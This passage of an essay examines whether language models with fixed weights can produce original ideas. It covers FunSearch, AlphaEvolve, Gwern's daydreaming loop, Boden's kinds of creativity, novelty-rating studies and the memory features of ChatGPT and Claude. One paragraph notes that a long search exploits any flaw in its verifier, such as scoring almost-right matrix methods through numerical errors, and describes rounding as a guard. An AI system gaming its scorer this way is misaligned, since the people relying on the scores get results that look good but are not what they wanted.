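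Silver and Sutton could fairly answer that finding a proof, unlike multiplication, isn't mechanical. If a prover has 30 possible steps at each point and the proof takes 20 steps, there are 30²⁰, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, possible sequences. No computer can try them all, so the prover needs a way to judge which steps are promising, and AlphaProof learned much of its judgment through practice. But then experience serves to guide the search, and human proofs can do that too. Experiments on reinforcement learning in language models can test how much practice adds to what a model learned from human text.

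There may already be a test of this view. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpoge and Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. thezvi's *AI #196* treats it as proved and mentions a version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Bauschard's *We Are Already Entering the Singularity* (2026) calls it a "claimed proof". If the proof holds up, the theorem was not in the training data, but this wouldn't refute Silver and Sutton, because developers now train language models partly on the models' own attempts, which is a form of experience.

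### Checking ideas against the world

Silver and Sutton's better argument is that relying on experts to judge new ideas limits what a system can discover. If a model is trained on experts' scores and they undervalue an unfamiliar proposal, training makes similar proposals less likely. Silver and Sutton call this limit an "impenetrable ceiling". Commentators scoring AlphaGo's 37th move when it was played would have marked it down, but AlphaGo won the game, and judging the move by that result gives it credit.

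People can often recognise a good idea that they couldn't have come up with, so the ceiling is higher than it may sound. It applies to ideas that people reject when they see them, which have included some of the most important ideas in science.

Similarly, deduction can't correct its own premises. Silver and Sutton imagine a system trained on the human thought of 300 years ago, which would have explained physical problems in Newton's terms. Such a system could have calculated Mercury's orbit to any number of decimal places, but the answer would still have been off by about 43 arcseconds (roughly a hundredth of a degree) per century. Further calculation from Newton's laws could not have exposed the error without observations of the planet.

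A scientific theory does have to be tested against observations, but the person who proposes it doesn't have to make them. Einstein made none of his own. Astronomers had published the discrepancy in Mercury's orbit decades before he explained it in 1915, and in 1919 others used an eclipse to test his prediction about the bending of starlight. Human text is full of such observations, so a language model trained on it learns from the results of many experiments as well as from many opinions.

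A thinker without a laboratory can't choose the next experiment and see the result. It has to rely on experiments that other people considered worth running, and testing an idea strange enough to be important may require one that nobody has considered. The handicap is much smaller in mathematics, where a proof checker can verify a proof without any physical experiment.

Grounded rewards such as profit, exam results and resting heart rate are easy to measure, but each is only a stand-in for what people want. A system can raise a student's Spanish exam score, for example, without improving their Spanish much. Silver and Sutton suggest letting users' satisfaction adjust how the system combines such measurements, which brings back human judgement, but only after the results are known. They also acknowledge that learning from the physical world is limited by how long events there take. AlphaZero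 could play another game of Go whenever it needed more data, but a drug trial takes much longer to produce results.

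## The view that a frozen model can be original through search and checking

Some researchers think trial and error can lead a language model to original results even if its weights never change. The frozen model proposes many candidates, a verifier rejects the bad ones, and the system stores the good ones and puts them back into the model's context so that it can build on them. Programming suits this method because a computer can often run a new program and measure how well it works within minutes, so a model can try thousands of programs on one problem.

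The model can succeed even if only one proposal in a million is an advance, as long as the verifier detects it. The only downside of the other proposals is the cost of generating and checking them.

### Gwern's daydreaming loop

The essay in which Gwern compares frozen models to people with amnesia also contains a proposal of this kind. Gwern noticed that people get ideas when they aren't trying to, such as a clever retort that arrives hours too late. He guesses that the brain keeps combining pairs of memories in the background and makes us aware only of the interesting results. He admits that he doesn't know how the brain does this, but a language model could run a similar process in four steps:

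1. Software draws two stored ideas at random from a database.
2. A prompt asks the model to find a link between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a research question.
3. A second prompt asks a model to act as a critic and score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. If the scores are high enough, the software saves the result in the database, where a later draw can combine it with something else.

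For example, one draw might pair the scent trails of ants with the routing of telephone calls. The model might then suggest that calls could leave markers on uncrowded routes for later calls to follow, an idea engineers had in the 1990s. Most draws would pair things with no useful connection, such as the boiling point of ethanol and the plot of *Hamlet*.

The loop can reach an idea with three ingredients in two steps, provided that two of them make something worth saving. It would miss a combination that is uninteresting until the third is added, but Gwern thinks these may be too rare to matter. He also suggests training the model on the successful combinations, whereas a frozen model would have to rely on the database alone.

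The loop works only if checking an idea is easier than generating it. Gwern's example is that laughing at a pun is easier than making one. Similarly, multiplying two 40-digit primes to check that they give an 80-digit number takes far less work than finding them from that number. If the critic were no better at recognising good ideas than the generator is at producing them, the database would fill with bad ideas. Gwern calls the search "dangerously self-adversarial" and wonders whether an outside judge should review each result before the software saves it.

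### How many ideas would the loop find?

Suppose the database holds 100,000 ideas, which form about 5 billion pairs (100,000 × 99,999 / 2). If one pair in ten million leads to a valuable new idea, testing every pair once would produce about 500 of them. Gwern doesn't give a hit rate, so this one is invented for illustration.

Each saved hit can be paired with everything in the database, so it adds about 100,000 new pairs. The 500 hits add about 50 million pairs, which at the same rate produce five more hits. Those five add about 500,000 pairs, which probably produce none, so the loop nearly stops after finding about 505 ideas.

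Gwern says the process is hard to exhaust because every hit adds so many combinations. But in this example, the 100,000 new pairs from each hit produce only 0.01 further hits on average. Each hit leads to at least one more, on average, only if the number of stored ideas times the hit rate is at least 1, which here would take ten million ideas. A smaller database could keep going if the hit rate were higher or if people kept adding new material.

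The critic's mistakes could be a bigger problem. If the critic recognises every good idea but also accepts one in every 10,000 worthless pairs, it will save about 500,000 worthless ideas along with the 500 good ones. When good ideas are this rare, the critic has to be extremely accurate as well as better than the generator.

Gwern loosely bases his upper bound for the extra cost, less than 20 to 1, on the human brain. In the same sentence he says a good solution might cost two orders of magnitude more, or 100 to 1, so both figures are rough guesses at best. He expects few ordinary users to pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight. Restricting the draws to topics the user cares about might not help, because the most valuable links may be between distant subjects. Researchers might pay, and AI companies might use the results to train cheaper models.

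The cost per hit depends mostly on the hit rate. If testing a pair costs a tenth of a cent (also an invented figure), testing all 5 billion pairs costs $5 million, or $10,000 per hit. That is a low price for a new drug target, but too much to pay for a pun.

### Growth from recombination

Gwern cites a model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones to support the claim that recombination can continue indefinitely. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) treats new ideas as recipes made from existing ingredients. Each of N ingredients is either in a recipe or not, so there are 2ᴺ possible recipes. Twenty ingredients give about a million recipes, and forty give about a trillion. Each recipe has a productivity drawn at random, and the economy uses the best one found so far.

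After K recipes, the chance that the next one beats the current best is about 1/K, so improvements become rarer. If very good recipes are as rare as in an exponential distribution, the best productivity grows only with the logarithm of K, so going from a thousand recipes to a million roughly doubles it. But if N ingredients give 2ᴺ recipes, the logarithm of K is proportional to N, and doubling the number of ingredients doubles the best productivity. If researchers increase the number of ingredients at a steady percentage rate, productivity also grows at a steady percentage rate, even though good ideas keep getting harder to find. With some other distributions, growth accelerates.

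The daydreaming loop gets only part of the benefit of this mathematics because it tests pairs, and the number of pairs grows much more slowly than the number of recipes of every size. If the database grows from 100,000 ideas to a million, the number of pairs rises a hundredfold, but the logarithm of that number rises by only about a fifth. In Jones's model, the same tenfold increase in ingredients would make the best recipe ten times as productive. The loop can build some larger combinations from the hits it saves, but only if the critic accepts the intermediate steps.

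Jones also assumes that researchers evaluate every recipe their ingredients allow. If they went from 40 ingredients to 41, they would have to test another trillion recipes. He treats the ability to process combinations as the real limit on growth, and he repeats a remark attributed to the economist George Akerlof that most combinations must be like "chicken ice cream". The model gives a good reason to think useful combinations won't run out, but it doesn't show how to find them among the useless ones.

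In the model, each recipe's productivity is independent of the others, so finding a good recipe doesn't help us decide where to look next. But for a search to be practical, small changes to a good candidate must be more likely than a fresh guess to produce a better one.

### FunSearch

Google DeepMind (2023) had already announced FunSearch, a system that searches this way. Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues describe it in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* as a frozen language model combined with a program that scores the model's proposals. The model was Codey, which Google had trained to write code, and the researchers did not train it further on their problems.

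One of those problems resembles the card game Set. Each of the game's 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature has three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. The largest collection that contains no set has 20 cards. The cap set problem is to find the largest such collection when there are more features. With eight features there are 6,561 cards, and the largest known collection had 496.

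Checking an answer is easy because any two cards determine the third that would complete a set. A computer only has to go through each pair and confirm that the third card is not in the collection. A collection of 512 cards has 130,816 pairs. Finding a large collection is much harder, and Romera-Paredes and colleagues put the search space at around 3¹⁶⁰⁰, a number with more than 760 digits.

FunSearch doesn't ask the model to list the cards. The model writes a short function that gives each card a priority, and a fixed program adds cards in that order, skipping any that would complete a set. The first function gives every card a priority of zero. The search then repeats these steps:

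1. The software picks two functions from a database, favouring those that are short and score well.
2. It shows them to the model in order of score, followed by the heading of a third version with the code left blank.
3. The model writes the third version.
4. The scoring program runs the new function. It discards functions that fail and saves the rest with their scores.

The software divides the database into separate groups, called islands, to keep the search from settling too early on one approach. Every four hours it empties the lower-scoring half of the islands and restarts each with the best function from one of the remaining islands.

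FunSearch found a collection of 512 cards, although only 4 of 140 runs did. It also raised a related lower bound on how fast cap sets grow with the number of features, from 2.2180 to 2.2202. This was the largest improvement in 20 years, but the best known upper bound is still much higher, at 2.756. People contributed to the improvement by noticing a symmetry in one of FunSearch's functions and restricting the next search to symmetric solutions, which let them tackle larger cases.

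The system also did well on bin packing, a practical problem in which items arrive one at a time and have to go into as few bins as possible. A standard rule puts each item in the fullest bin with room for it. FunSearch found a better rule, which does this only when the fit is very tight and so avoids leaving small gaps that nothing will fill. On simulated lists of 100,000 items, the standard rule used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more.

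### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that the system can revise hundreds of lines of code, while FunSearch was limited to a function of 10 to 20 lines. It needs thousands of proposals from the model, where FunSearch used millions. A faster version of Google's Gemini model generates many ideas, and a stronger version occasionally contributes a better one.

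AlphaEvolve also keeps its programs in a database with their scores and shows the model a selection of them. The prompt can include papers, instructions and the results of earlier runs. AlphaEvolve runs easy tests on new programs first, then runs more demanding tests on only the promising ones. It works better with stronger models, whereas FunSearch got no benefit from larger ones.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. The ordinary method needs 64 multiplications for two 4 × 4 matrices, and in 1969 Volker Strassen found one that needs 49. AlphaEvolve wrote a search program that found a method that needs 48 and also works for complex numbers. Methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but mathematicians can't apply them repeatedly to multiply larger matrices, which is the main use of Strassen's method. AlphaEvolve produced the search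 program by making 15 successive changes to a simple starting program.

Novikov and colleagues also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. For example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central sphere in 11 dimensions without overlapping. The previous record was 592.

Google uses some of the system's other results. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a rule for scheduling jobs recovers on average 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Another discovery made an important calculation in Gemini 23% faster, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%. A frozen model thus helped its developer train its successors in a small way, though the discovery went into the training software and not into any model's weights.

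The researcher Mario Krenn called the paper "quite spectacular" in Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*. The computer scientist Ernest Davis was more doubtful about the mathematics. Davis points out in *Some comments on AlphaEvolve* (2025) that the 48-multiplication method uses complex numbers even when the matrices contain only real ones. Multiplying two complex numbers takes three ordinary multiplications, so the true count for real matrices is between 50 and 144. He also suspects that mathematicians will learn more from the theoretical work that led to 592 spheres than from a search that found one more. Davis says he isn't a mathematician, but he is right that a result can be new without being very important.

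Other groups soon built similar systems. *CodeEvolve* (2025) is an open-source version that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks, so the method doesn't depend on Google's private models. *CVEvolve* (2026) searches for algorithms that process scientific data. Researchers have also put AlphaEvolve itself to new uses. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions that it had been used to prove new limits on how well any fast algorithm can approximate certain problems, including a version of the travelling salesman problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to software for computing on encrypted data.

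### Is this just random search?

The software engineer Sean Goedecke doesn't think a system that pairs a model with a verifier shows much originality on the model's part. In *Why can't language models come up with new ideas?*, he accepts that models could have new ideas, since people also get theirs by recombining what they know. But he compares the model in such a system to a random number generator attached to a program that recognises primes. Together they would find new primes, but nobody would call the generator clever.

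The comparison works for primes because they are common. Roughly one in 90 numbers with up to 40 digits is prime, so random guessing soon finds one. It would almost never find a cap set of 512 cards, so the model's guesses have to be much better than random for the verifier to accept any.

Romera-Paredes and colleagues tested this by replacing the language model with a program that made random changes to the code. They adjusted its list of possible changes with FunSearch's best solutions in mind. The task was to build a mathematical object with 3,003 parts that helps to construct large cap sets. Two of five runs with the language model completed it, while every run with random changes stalled at least 240 parts short, even after more than 50 million programs. Random changes couldn't replace what the model had learned from human code, but they did better than the researchers had expected,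 so the rest of the system deserves part of the credit.

### The store is a kind of accumulation

A defender of the original objection could answer that FunSearch does accumulate knowledge, because its database grows throughout the search and each new function builds on earlier ones. The researchers tested FunSearch without this accumulation. The model received only the starting prompt each time, and the software picked the best of its many answers. None of these five runs completed the object with 3,003 parts.

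This was a small test on one task, but it supports the premise that a thinker needs to accumulate knowledge to get far from where it started. It also counts against the premise that fixed weights prevent accumulation, at least if we judge the deployed system as a whole. The frozen model kept nothing, while the system kept thousands of scored programs and used them to reach a result that was new to the world. (Some later systems also change the weights during a search, so their results can't settle whether a store is enough.)

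So people who hold the search view must concede about half of the objection. They can no longer claim that accumulation is irrelevant to originality, only that it doesn't have to happen in the weights.

These systems also accumulate very narrow knowledge. FunSearch's database of cap set functions is useless for bin packing, and the search starts again from a simple program for each new problem. After a hundred problems, the model would be no better at choosing a first approach to the next one. Patel's editors, by contrast, got better at the whole job. Gwern's database would cover every subject and might come closer to that kind of general improvement, but his essay describes no working version.

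The search also meets part of Silver and Sutton's demand for experience, because the scores come from running the programs rather than from human text.

### The need for a cheap verifier

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve can search so widely because a computer does the checking. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say FunSearch works best when the scoring is fast and shows degrees of improvement. A collection of 500 cards is better than one of 496, so the score rises as the search gets closer to its goal. A proof is either valid or not, so they placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope. The mathematical results of 2026 show that this limit does not apply to language models in general.

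Because AlphaEvolve makes fewer proposals, each test can be more expensive. At $1,000 per test, testing a million proposals would cost $1 billion, while testing 5,000 would cost $5 million. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing time to test a single proposal. Novikov and colleagues still exclude tasks that require experiments done by hand, which rules out much of chemistry, biology and medicine.

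The verifier also has to measure exactly what people want, because a long search will find any weakness in it. A matrix multiplication method that is almost right could score well through small numerical errors. To prevent this, Novikov and colleagues rounded the numbers in each candidate method to whole or half numbers before checking it. A score for "usefulness" is much harder to protect this way. Gwern's critic would have to judge ideas by how they read, so it could undervalue unfamiliar ones, as Silver and Sutton's human experts could.

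### People choose the problem and the score

Novikov and colleagues write that a person defines "What?" and AlphaEvolve figures out "How?". The person chooses the question, writes the scoring program and supplies a starting program. Davis notes that distinguished mathematicians, including Terence Tao, suggested the problems AlphaEvolve worked on. DeepMind published only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve improved the best known result. It didn't report how much human time each took or how many attempts failed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the success came from the people involved.

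Mathematicians also solve problems that other people posed, and we still call their solutions original, so the 512-card collection is no less new because people posed the problem. But many major new ideas begin with a question nobody had thought to ask, and a system that only improves a given score can't produce those ideas. Gwern's loop is more ambitious because it would search for questions as well as answers, but for the same reason it can't have a simple scoring program.

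Choosing how to score solutions can take more learning than searching for them. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months working out which constraints and scores would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. They learned from its early results what they had failed to specify, then tried again. The experts, not AlphaEvolve, learned how to set up the next search, although AlphaEvolve could store the programs from each one.

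## What counts as a novel idea

FunSearch's collection of 512 cards was new to mathematics, but few people would rank it with the theory of relativity. A critic who says language models can't be original may be thinking of relativity, while a defender who says they already have been may be thinking of the cards. The two could agree on every fact and disagree only about what counts as original. Strictly, an idea can be novel without achieving even as much as the cards did. When Goedecke asks a model for comments on an unpublished draft, all its comments are new ideas in a trivial sense, because nobody else has read the draft.

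Psychologists who study creativity usually require a creative product to be both original and effective, which Mark Runco and Garrett Jaeger called the standard definition in 2012. A page of random letters is almost certainly original, but useless. When the product is a claim about the world or about mathematics, being effective means being both correct and valuable. A correct count of the commas in today's newspaper is probably new, but worthless. A flawed proof of a famous conjecture would be valuable if it were correct.

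The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden adds a third condition. In *Creativity in a Nutshell* (Boden, 2004), she defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. She thinks creativity comes in degrees, so she would rather ask how creative an idea is, and in what way, than whether it is creative.

### New to whom?

Boden distinguishes psychological creativity, where an idea is new to the person who has it, from historical creativity, where nobody is known to have had it before. If a twelve-year-old girl who has never read *Macbeth* compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve, Boden would still call her creative, even though Shakespeare made the comparison first.

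The objection to language models is about historical creativity. Forgetting doesn't directly prevent it. If a model has a new idea on Monday and keeps no record, the idea was still new to the world on Monday. But if the model has the same idea on Tuesday, it can't tell that it is repeating itself, and the idea will be new to the copy running that day.

It is also hard to tell whether an idea was new to the model. The girl's teacher can find out whether she has read *Macbeth*, but a model is trained on a large part of the internet, so an idea that looks like its own may come from an obscure paper in its training data.

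### Combining ideas, exploring a space and changing it

Boden describes three ways to reach a new idea. One is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system.

Another is to explore what Boden calls a conceptual space, an established style of thinking with its own rules, such as a branch of chemistry or a form of verse. A poet who writes a new limerick explores the space of limericks. Some spaces are so small that people have tried every possible move, as in noughts and crosses, while others will never run out. Boden compares the explorer to a driver who leaves the motorway and finds a village that was already on the map.

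The third way is to change the rules that determine which ideas are possible. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) gives the invention of non-Euclidean geometry as an example. In Euclid's geometry, if a point is not on a straight line, exactly one line through that point never meets the first line. In the 1820s, János Bolyai and Nikolai Lobachevsky independently developed a geometry with many such lines, which Euclid's rules exclude.

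*Universe of Thoughts* (2025), a paper on creative reasoning in language models, restates the distinction in terms of what changes. Combination changes where the parts of a solution come from. Exploration changes the solution but keeps the rules that decide which solutions are allowed, and transformation changes those rules.

The classification therefore depends on which rules define the space. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity* lists AlphaGo's 37th move as exploration, which is right if the space is everything the rules of Go permit. But if the space is defined by the conventions of professional play, the move broke them and looks more like a transformation.

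*Disclosure and dissolution* (2026) objects that Boden's vocabulary makes it easy to classify whatever AI does as "sophisticated search" and conclude that it isn't really creative. People can misuse the terms that way, but Boden didn't. In *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009), she holds that AI can model all three kinds of creativity.

### What each kind requires

Combining ideas well takes plenty of stored knowledge, a way to find links, and some judgement about which links have a point. Boden wrote in 2004 that a computer would need to match humans in all three to make a subtle joke, and she did not expect this soon. Her best example at the time was a program that made puns of the kind eight-year-olds know. Pretraining has since supplied the stored knowledge. Finding and judging links does not require learning anything further, so fixed weights are no obstacle in principle.

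Exploration requires search and a way to recognise good finds (a verifier). A long search also benefits from a record of earlier attempts, but this record can be stored outside the model's weights, as it was in FunSearch.

Transformation requires a way to change the rules and a test that doesn't assume the old ones. Boden thinks changing the rules is fairly easy, because programs of her time could already change their own rules at random. The hard part was stating human values clearly enough for the program to pick out the good results, so in programs that evolved pictures, a person usually chose them.

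Geometry fits her account. Denying Euclid's assumption takes one sentence, but mathematicians did not show until 1868 that the new geometry was as free of contradiction as the old. The work also required new concepts, such as the amount by which the angles of a triangle fall short of 180 degrees. This shortfall grows with the triangle's area, and Euclid did not need the concept. Anyone developing such a theory has to form these concepts along the way and retain them until the work is done. Researchers disagree about whether a model with fixed weights can do that.

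The premise that a thinker must accumulate knowledge to get far from its starting point is most plausible for transformation and least plausible for a good analogy, which someone who already knows both subjects can find in a moment.

### Expert ratings before and after a test

The best-known attempt to measure novelty in model output is now dated, because it used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from June 2024. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 researchers in natural language processing (the computing of human language) to each write one idea for a new way of prompting language models. The model read papers related to the same topics and wrote 4,000 short ideas for each topic. Software removed near-duplicates, and the model developed the remaining ideas and ranked them in a tournament.

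A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style to hide their origin, and 79 experts reviewed them blind. On a scale of 1 to 10 for novelty, the model's ideas averaged 5.64 and the researchers' ideas averaged 4.84. The difference was statistically significant whether Si and colleagues treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point.

The researchers may not have offered their best ideas. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they placed it in only the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers barely agreed with each other. When half of them picked out the best and worst ideas, the other half agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Goedecke thinks the model's ideas were only more random than the human ones, not good or promising.

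A follow-up put the ideas to the test. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation-Execution Gap*, randomly assigned one idea each to 43 researchers, who had three months to carry it out. Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the model. The researchers spent 103 hours on average and wrote up their experiments in a short paper, and 58 experts reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. The average scores, again from 1 to 10, were:

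| | People's ideas, before | People's ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the people's ideas on every measure. The model's ideas also ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects the final differences weren't statistically significant. The study shows that the model's lead disappeared, not that the people's ideas were better.

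This is largely because the first reviewers had to guess how the experiments would turn out. One wrote that a proposal would be exciting enough to publish if the results showed a significant improvement. The later reviewers had the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements. Some of the model's proposals also called for more than the researchers could afford. Six included studies with human judges, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring, but leaving those six out didn't change the conclusions.

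The fall in the novelty score is stranger, because testing an idea doesn't change how new it is. New reviewers can't easily explain the drop, because the human ideas also got new reviewers and their novelty score hardly moved. Most likely, the first score partly measured how fresh a proposal sounded. For both groups, most scores given before the test were only weakly related to those given after it.

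All the ideas concerned prompting, and the model is more than two years old, so the results are weak evidence of what current models can do. But the problem with rating untested ideas applies to any model.

### Borrowed ideas that look new

Experts can also miss a source that they aren't looking for. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) told 13 experts to assume that model-written research documents contained copied ideas and to find the originals. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals that Gupta and Pruthi generated with nearly the same software Si and colleagues used, four sample proposals from that earlier study, and ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers.

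The experts reported serious borrowing in 18 of the 50 documents (36%). Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the source papers' authors, who confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of all the documents). In seven of the 12, the proposed method matched an existing one step for step. Two of the four sample proposals were among the confirmed cases. The experts rated only two documents completely original.

The software's own plagiarism check searches for similar papers and asks a model to compare them. It rejected only about 1% of proposals, and it passed the documents that matched an earlier method step for step.

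The study had no human comparison group, so we can't tell how many human researchers' proposals would fail such a determined search. The instruction to presume plagiarism may also have made the experts stricter. Seven of the 12 confirmed cases were direct copies. In the other five, a large part of the method mixed pieces of two or three earlier works without credit. That is bad scholarship, but Boden's first kind of creativity also consists of mixing known pieces, and some of those mixtures may have been new.

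### Low variety and one original answer

Other researchers have measured how much a model's answers differ from one another. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests based on what people had asked a chatbot and collected 50 answers per request from each of more than 70 models. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then compared the lists. A similarity of 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction.

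In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, ask how high these similarities would be if the answers contained different ideas. Jiang and colleagues' reference point was answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.1, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of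 their similarity does come from repeated ideas. Neither study collected answers from people, who might also repeat each other often.

The most famous example in the dispute is the request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models, and 80.5% of them compared time to a river. The answers contained 36 other comparisons, 23 of which appeared in fewer than seven answers each. However, 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. Changing the prompt reliably increased the variety, which suggests that the models can produce less obvious answers than their first ones.

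A set of answers can have little variety and still include an original one, because originality depends on how a single answer compares with everything that came before. Suppose a model gives an original answer once in 1,000 attempts and a stock answer otherwise. Its answers will be very similar on average. If the attempts are independent, 50 of them have about a 5% chance of including an original answer (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), but 5,000 have a chance above 99%. A study of 50 answers would therefore usually find only stock answers, while a search through 5,000 with a good verifier would probably find an original one.

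Answers can also be varied without being good. If a program compared time to a random noun on each run, hardly any of its comparisons would be worth keeping.

Low variety still matters in a search, because repeated answers use up computation. In the first study by Si and colleagues, only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas on each topic were distinct by their measure, and new batches contained fewer and fewer distinct ideas. The calculation above assumes that the chance of an original answer stays at one in 1,000. If the model never produces anything close to an original answer, the chance is practically zero and more attempts won't help.

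### An exact test on small problems

Originality is easier to measure when researchers control everything the model has seen. In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) built small tasks based on Boden's first two kinds of creativity. One task resembles the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The punchline comes last, but the writer has to think of it first because it links spies to shoes.

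In the abstract version, parents and their children replace the words. The model sees examples that name two children followed by the parent they share, and it has to produce more such triples from the relationships it has learned. A triple counts only if it is valid, differs from the model's other outputs and didn't appear in training. The score is

(number of different valid outputs that were not in the training data) / (total number of outputs).

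If a model produces 100 triples and 90 are valid, but 50 of those come from the training data and 15 of the other 40 are repeats, 25 remain and the score is 25/100, or 0.25.

Models trained as usual, to predict one token at a time, scored lower than models trained to predict several tokens together and repeated more of their training examples. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that next-token training is short-sighted here because the task requires planning the whole triple. They also found that training with a random string at the start of each example produced about as much originality as the usual method of adding randomness when the model chooses each token, and sometimes more.

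These models produced new items after their weights were fixed, and the number depended on how they had been trained. So a lack of originality can come from the training method, even when the task gives the model no reason to learn more. But a new triple follows the same pattern as the old ones. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that this is much simpler than the novelty real work requires, and they left out transformation.

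### How well models judge novelty

Gwern's daydreaming loop needs a critic that can tell which ideas are new. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) introduced a test of this ability using 1,381 research ideas judged by human experts. Models that reason at length before answering did better than models that don't, but all of them had trouble.

In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.4, to rate the novelty of ideas from 1 to 5 and give reasons. The models received related papers with each idea. On a measure that gives equal weight to each of the five ratings, the best model scored 17.1 out of 100. Random guessing would score about 20 if the five ratings were equally common. The models mostly chose the middle ratings and almost never correctly identified the least and most novel ideas.

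Yet their written reasons included roughly 60% to 80% of the experts' points. Schopf and colleagues conclude that the models recognise more than their ratings reflect. When they trained a simple classifier to predict the rating from the internal state of open models at the end of the models' reasoning, the best score rose to 25.2. That is still too low for a critic that has to find one good idea among thousands.

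Models make the opposite mistake with model-written questions. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) reports that model judges consistently rated research questions written by models as highly novel, but human experts disagreed. Many of the questions were narrow or stayed close to a source paper. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites related evidence that model-written reviews of papers focus on technical validity and put less emphasis on novelty than experts' reviews do.

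*HindSight* (2026) evaluates ideas by checking whether they match later papers, instead of relying on opinions. Among 200 model-written ideas, those that a model judge had rated more novel were less likely to have a match (a correlation of −0.29). This is only moderate evidence against the judge, because the test favors ideas that anticipate where a field is going and might fail one that was too original for its time.

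FunSearch didn't need a judge of novelty because there was a known record to beat. Most fields have no such record, so someone has to search the earlier literature for an idea and test it separately.

### Criteria for a claimed discovery

Four questions help to assess a discovery that someone credits to a model. FunSearch's 512 cards show how they work:

1. Is it absent from prior work? Someone who knows the field should have looked hard for a source. The 512 cards beat a published record.
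2. Is it correct? A proof checker, an experiment or independent experts should have confirmed it. A computer can do this for the cards.
3. Is it valuable? People should want the result for more than its novelty. Mathematicians had been looking for larger collections for years, although the problem matters to few people outside the field.
4. Did it take a new concept, or did known ones suffice? Both routes can lead to something original, but only a new concept would test the claim that fixed weights rule such concepts out. FunSearch explored a known space, using ordinary code and a problem that people had already defined.

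## What deployed systems carry from one task to the next

Forming a new concept can take months, and a system can build on its earlier work only if it retains some of it. The chatbots and coding agents on sale in late 2026 nearly always retain it as notes. A few companies also update the model's weights in response to use, which is usually much slower than saving notes.

### What ChatGPT and Claude remember

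According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list that the model added to during conversations, usually on a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The list missed most of what users didn't ask it to record, and its items went out of date. In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, called dreaming, that goes through past chats and writes down what seems useful. The 2026 version also revises its notes. For example, a note that a user is going to Singapore in July becomes a note that she went there in July 2026, and ChatGPT then suggests restaurants near her home when she wants a takeaway.

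OpenAI's process keeps facts about a person up to date. Despite the similar name, it has little in common with Gwern's daydreaming loop, which would combine stored ideas in search of new ones.

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT looks for relevant material only when that is likely to improve the response. Depending on the user's plan and region, it can draw on past chats, saved items, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Users can read and correct a summary of what it remembers, although the summary leaves some things out.

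Claude's memory used to be a summary of the user's conversations that the software updated every 24 hours. Since August 2026, Claude has added to its memory during conversations, according to Android Authority's *Claude Cowork will now remember your conversations with chat* (2026). It writes short files, one per topic, which the user can edit. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a user who explains once how her team defines its metrics, after which every quarterly review uses those definitions.

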